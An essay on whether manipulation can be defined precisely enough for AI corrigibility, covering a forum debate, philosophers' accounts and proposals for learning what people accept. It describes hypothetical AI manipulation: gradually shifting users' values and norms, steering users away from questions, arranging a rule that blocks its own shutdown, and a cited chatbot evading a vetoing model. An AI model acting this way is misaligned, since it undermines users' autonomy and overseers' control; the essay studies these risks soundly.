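In April 2018, participants in an online forum argued about whether manipulation is a natural category. One writer imagined a superintelligent AI that resembles a messiah. People regard it as corrigible because it listens to criticism, explains its intentions and sincerely tries to help. But a human messiah with these qualities might still tell his followers to drink cyanide, and they might do it.

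In the writer's story, people upload their minds to a virtual world and ask the AI to make it wonderful. They approve of every step and end up in permanent bliss. The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks the AI to help suffering wild animals. The AI concedes that the uploaded people would have wanted this if they had thought about it before entering their bliss, but it won't interrupt them to ask. It works for their approval, and they would disapprove of the interruption.

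The writer thought that an AI could corrupt people like this and still be corrigible. People often influence each other while honestly believing they are only helping, though an onlooker might call the same behaviour manipulative. An AI could make the same mistake. *Reframing misaligned AGI's* compares an AI that learns from human approval to a friend who misses important nuances, dismisses concerns, and then becomes drastically more powerful.

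A critic replied that it doesn't matter what the AI thinks it is doing. The critic argued that optimising its behaviour to have some effect on the human is almost exactly what corrigibility is supposed to exclude, and couldn't see where the corruption would come from without such optimisation.

The writer answered that an AI that seeks present approval can still affect people in many ways that approval doesn't settle. The writer compared this to the very confusing instruction to keep an infant alive in the wilderness without trying to affect it in any other way. The critic thought nothing was left to settle, since the AI takes whichever action has the highest expected approval.

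A rule that tells an AI to take the action with the highest approval rating picks a definite action, but that action can have large effects that the rule doesn't score. Suppose two answers would get approval ratings of 9.0 and 9.1, and the second also makes the user a little more devout. The AI gives the second answer because its rating is higher. After thousands of such answers, the user may have very different values, although the AI never optimised for the change.

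Another participant gave a case that the critic's criterion does cover. Someone asks an AI to help them survive, and it converts them to a religion because a church would give them a support group. The AI's supervisors may regard the conversion as education, but the criterion rules it out because the AI chose it for its effect on the person. The criterion would also rule out a teacher's efforts to correct a pupil's mistake.

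The messiah post quoted Paul Christiano's description of corrigibility, in which an AI helps people stay informed and in control. Later that month, Stuart Armstrong objected in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that nobody knew how to ensure even that an AI's answers are informative or accurate. Christiano agreed that if corrigibility is a useful concept, nobody had yet defined it precisely.

### Philosophers' definitions

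Philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation without relying on uncaused choices, so their results are a reasonable check on Byrnes's guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most of their accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The table splits the first group into three versions.

| What makes influence manipulative | A case that fits | A counterexample |
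|---|---|---|
| It bypasses deliberation completely | Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine | A guilt trip, which the victim can think about before giving in |
| It works because the target doesn't notice it | Misdirection | A teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone |
| It influences people by non-rational means | An appeal to unconscious motives | A graphic picture of what smoking does, which isn't obviously manipulative |
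| It tricks people into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention | Iago makes Othello jealous | A friend who threatens to sulk, and means it |
| It puts pressure on people, short of coercion | A doctor makes clear that refusing a drug will upset them | Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello |

Pressure is the easiest form of manipulation to add to a formal model, because the modeller only has to compare the payoff from refusing before and after the AI acts. Suppose continuing a chat is worth −0.5 to a user and leaving is worth 0, so the user would leave. If the chatbot makes leaving unpleasant enough to be worth −1, the user stays. The modeller can represent this as a 1-point drop in the payoff from leaving, without describing the chatbot's words. The modeller still has to decide how large a drop counts as coercion. Defining manipulation as pressure also leaves out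 pure trickery, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it covers some manipulation.

Another test for manipulation is whether the influence depends on being hidden. Alan Strudler suggests that manipulation works only because the person is unaware of the chain of events that changes their behaviour. A modeller could add a variable for whether the user knows how the chatbot is influencing them, and set it by intervention. Suppose a chatbot's guilt-laden goodbye keeps 60% of the users who wanted to leave when they don't know that the company designed it to keep them, and 55% when they do. The test would attribute only 5 of the 60 points to concealment and would miss the guilt, which accounts for most of the effect.

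Trickery is harder to model. On Robert Noggle's 1996 account, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it is broad enough to avoid the counterexamples to accounts based on hidden influence or bypassed reason, but argues that it also fails. A model that contains the true state of the world can identify a false belief, but to identify excessive guilt or misplaced attention, it would also need a rule for how much guilt or attention each situation deserves. That rule would contain much of the missing definition of manipulation.

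The account also needs to say whose ideals count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant attempt to define manipulation in terms of the influencer. On such a view, the influencer's ideals count, so an AI manipulates someone if it tries to give them a belief that the AI itself considers false. Like other tests of an AI's aim, this requires developers to read the AI's beliefs, and it doesn't count honest mistakes as manipulation. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which in a formal model would be whatever the modeller believes.

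A definition that counts either trickery or pressure as manipulation covers many more cases, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle's 2025 theory is that both cause mistakes. A trick produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. This resembles Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition, which fails when somebody leaves an AI running even though their information favours stopping it. A formal version of the idea therefore already exists, at least for the decision to shut an AI down.

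Massimo Renzo similarly describes manipulation as deliberately getting people to respond badly to their reasons for acting. The encyclopedia raises the question of which reasons he means, since the reasons a person has given their evidence can differ from the reasons they have given all the facts. A modeller faces the same choice with vigilance, and has to calculate it from either what the person knows or what the AI knows.

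Joel Rudinow's example of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward is a problem even for these broader accounts. The man fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The officer takes him to the hospital, where the psychiatrist sees through the act but has to admit him because of a hospital rule. The man has manipulated the psychiatrist without deceiving her or leading her into a mistake. An AI could similarly get an organisation to adopt a rule that forbids the AI's operator from switching it off.

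On Michael Klenk's account, a manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. This definition suits AI because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. It also seems not to count a teacher as manipulative if the teacher wants pupils to see why a theorem is true. Developers could test an AI for such disregard by changing the facts so that a message no longer gives the user a good reason, then checking whether the AI still sends it. A chatbot that promises a recipe to people who don't want one would fail. Wearing smart clothes to a job interview might fail too, since clothes are weak evidence of how someone works, yet few people would call it manipulative.

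Some philosophers have concluded that no exact definition will work. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses, hiding what one is doing and having unwanted effects. No single feature is necessary, and cases shade gradually from clear manipulation into harmless influence. A modeller could score each feature and penalise high totals, but an AI would then look for effective influence just below the limit, as in the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation. A court can decide whether the law should cover a tactic that nobody foresaw, and an AI's designers would need some other way to make such decisions.

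### Learning what people accept

An AI could learn which kinds of influence people in general consider good or bad, and what the particular person it is talking to thinks, and then use only the good kinds. Byrnes describes this as giving up the search for a True Name and relying on real or simulated human judgement. Philosophers' failure to agree on a definition would matter less, because people can often recognise manipulation without being able to define it.

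He objects that an AI with a goal of its own can change the judgements it has learned. He imagines one that aims to maximise pleasure in the world and to respect social norms. Since people currently reject a life of drugged bliss, it doesn't impose one. But over many conversations, it could move the norms towards accepting such a life without breaking any of them.

To see how the drift could work, suppose a single number measures how forceful an influence is, and people accept anything up to 1 point above what they are used to. Each influence they accept raises what they are used to by 0.1. An AI that always stays 0.5 above that level never meets an objection. After 100 conversations, people are used to influence 10 points stronger than at the start, ten times the margin they would originally have accepted. The messiah post raises a similar worry, that most of the outcomes people could reach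 through suggestions they enthusiastically endorse are bad.

Byrnes can also imagine the method working if the part of the AI that cares about norms notices the overall pattern and objects to it, but he doesn't know how to ensure this. He has considered making an AI that is brilliant at engineering but bad at influencing people, and expects a sufficiently capable AI to overcome this limitation. His argument is about future AI with motives modelled on the human brain's, and he declines to say how far it applies to language models. Experiments by Williams and colleagues offer some evidence on that question, since their chatbot found ways round the judgements of a vetoing model.

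A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that learned judgement is good enough. Users could tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to ask them about borderline cases. An AI that liked pink ponies, for example, would have to admit that it planned to keep describing futures full of them in glowing terms. The user could then forbid this or decide that it was harmless. The commenter thought that a user who ended up wanting more ponies after such honest treatment would have lost very little.

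An opponent thought that the user's standards offer little protection once an AI is working around them. The AI could steer the user away from asking the awkward question, or arrange for somebody more trusting to ask it. At each step the user would sincerely deny that anything manipulative had happened, though they would have been horrified to read the full sequence in advance. The defender answered that an AI that truly wanted to obey the instruction would use all its intelligence to detect manipulation, and would have no reason to fool itself. They disagreed mainly about whether developers could make the desire to obey stronger than all the AI's other desires combined.

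Asking for consent beforehand has a similar limit. People agree to let therapists and coaches change them, and one commenter took this as a clear case of acceptable influence. Another pointed out that some clients later feel their therapist manipulated them. When those clients agreed, they were only predicting that they would be glad of the changes.

Developers could instead judge the AI's influence against a record of what people accepted before they met it. This would stop the drift in the invented example, but any later change in people's standards would also count against the AI, even if it came from honest argument. Developers could also use judges who have never spoken to the AI. That would help while only a few people use it, but once most people do, even these judges will have picked up some of their standards from friends and colleagues who use it.
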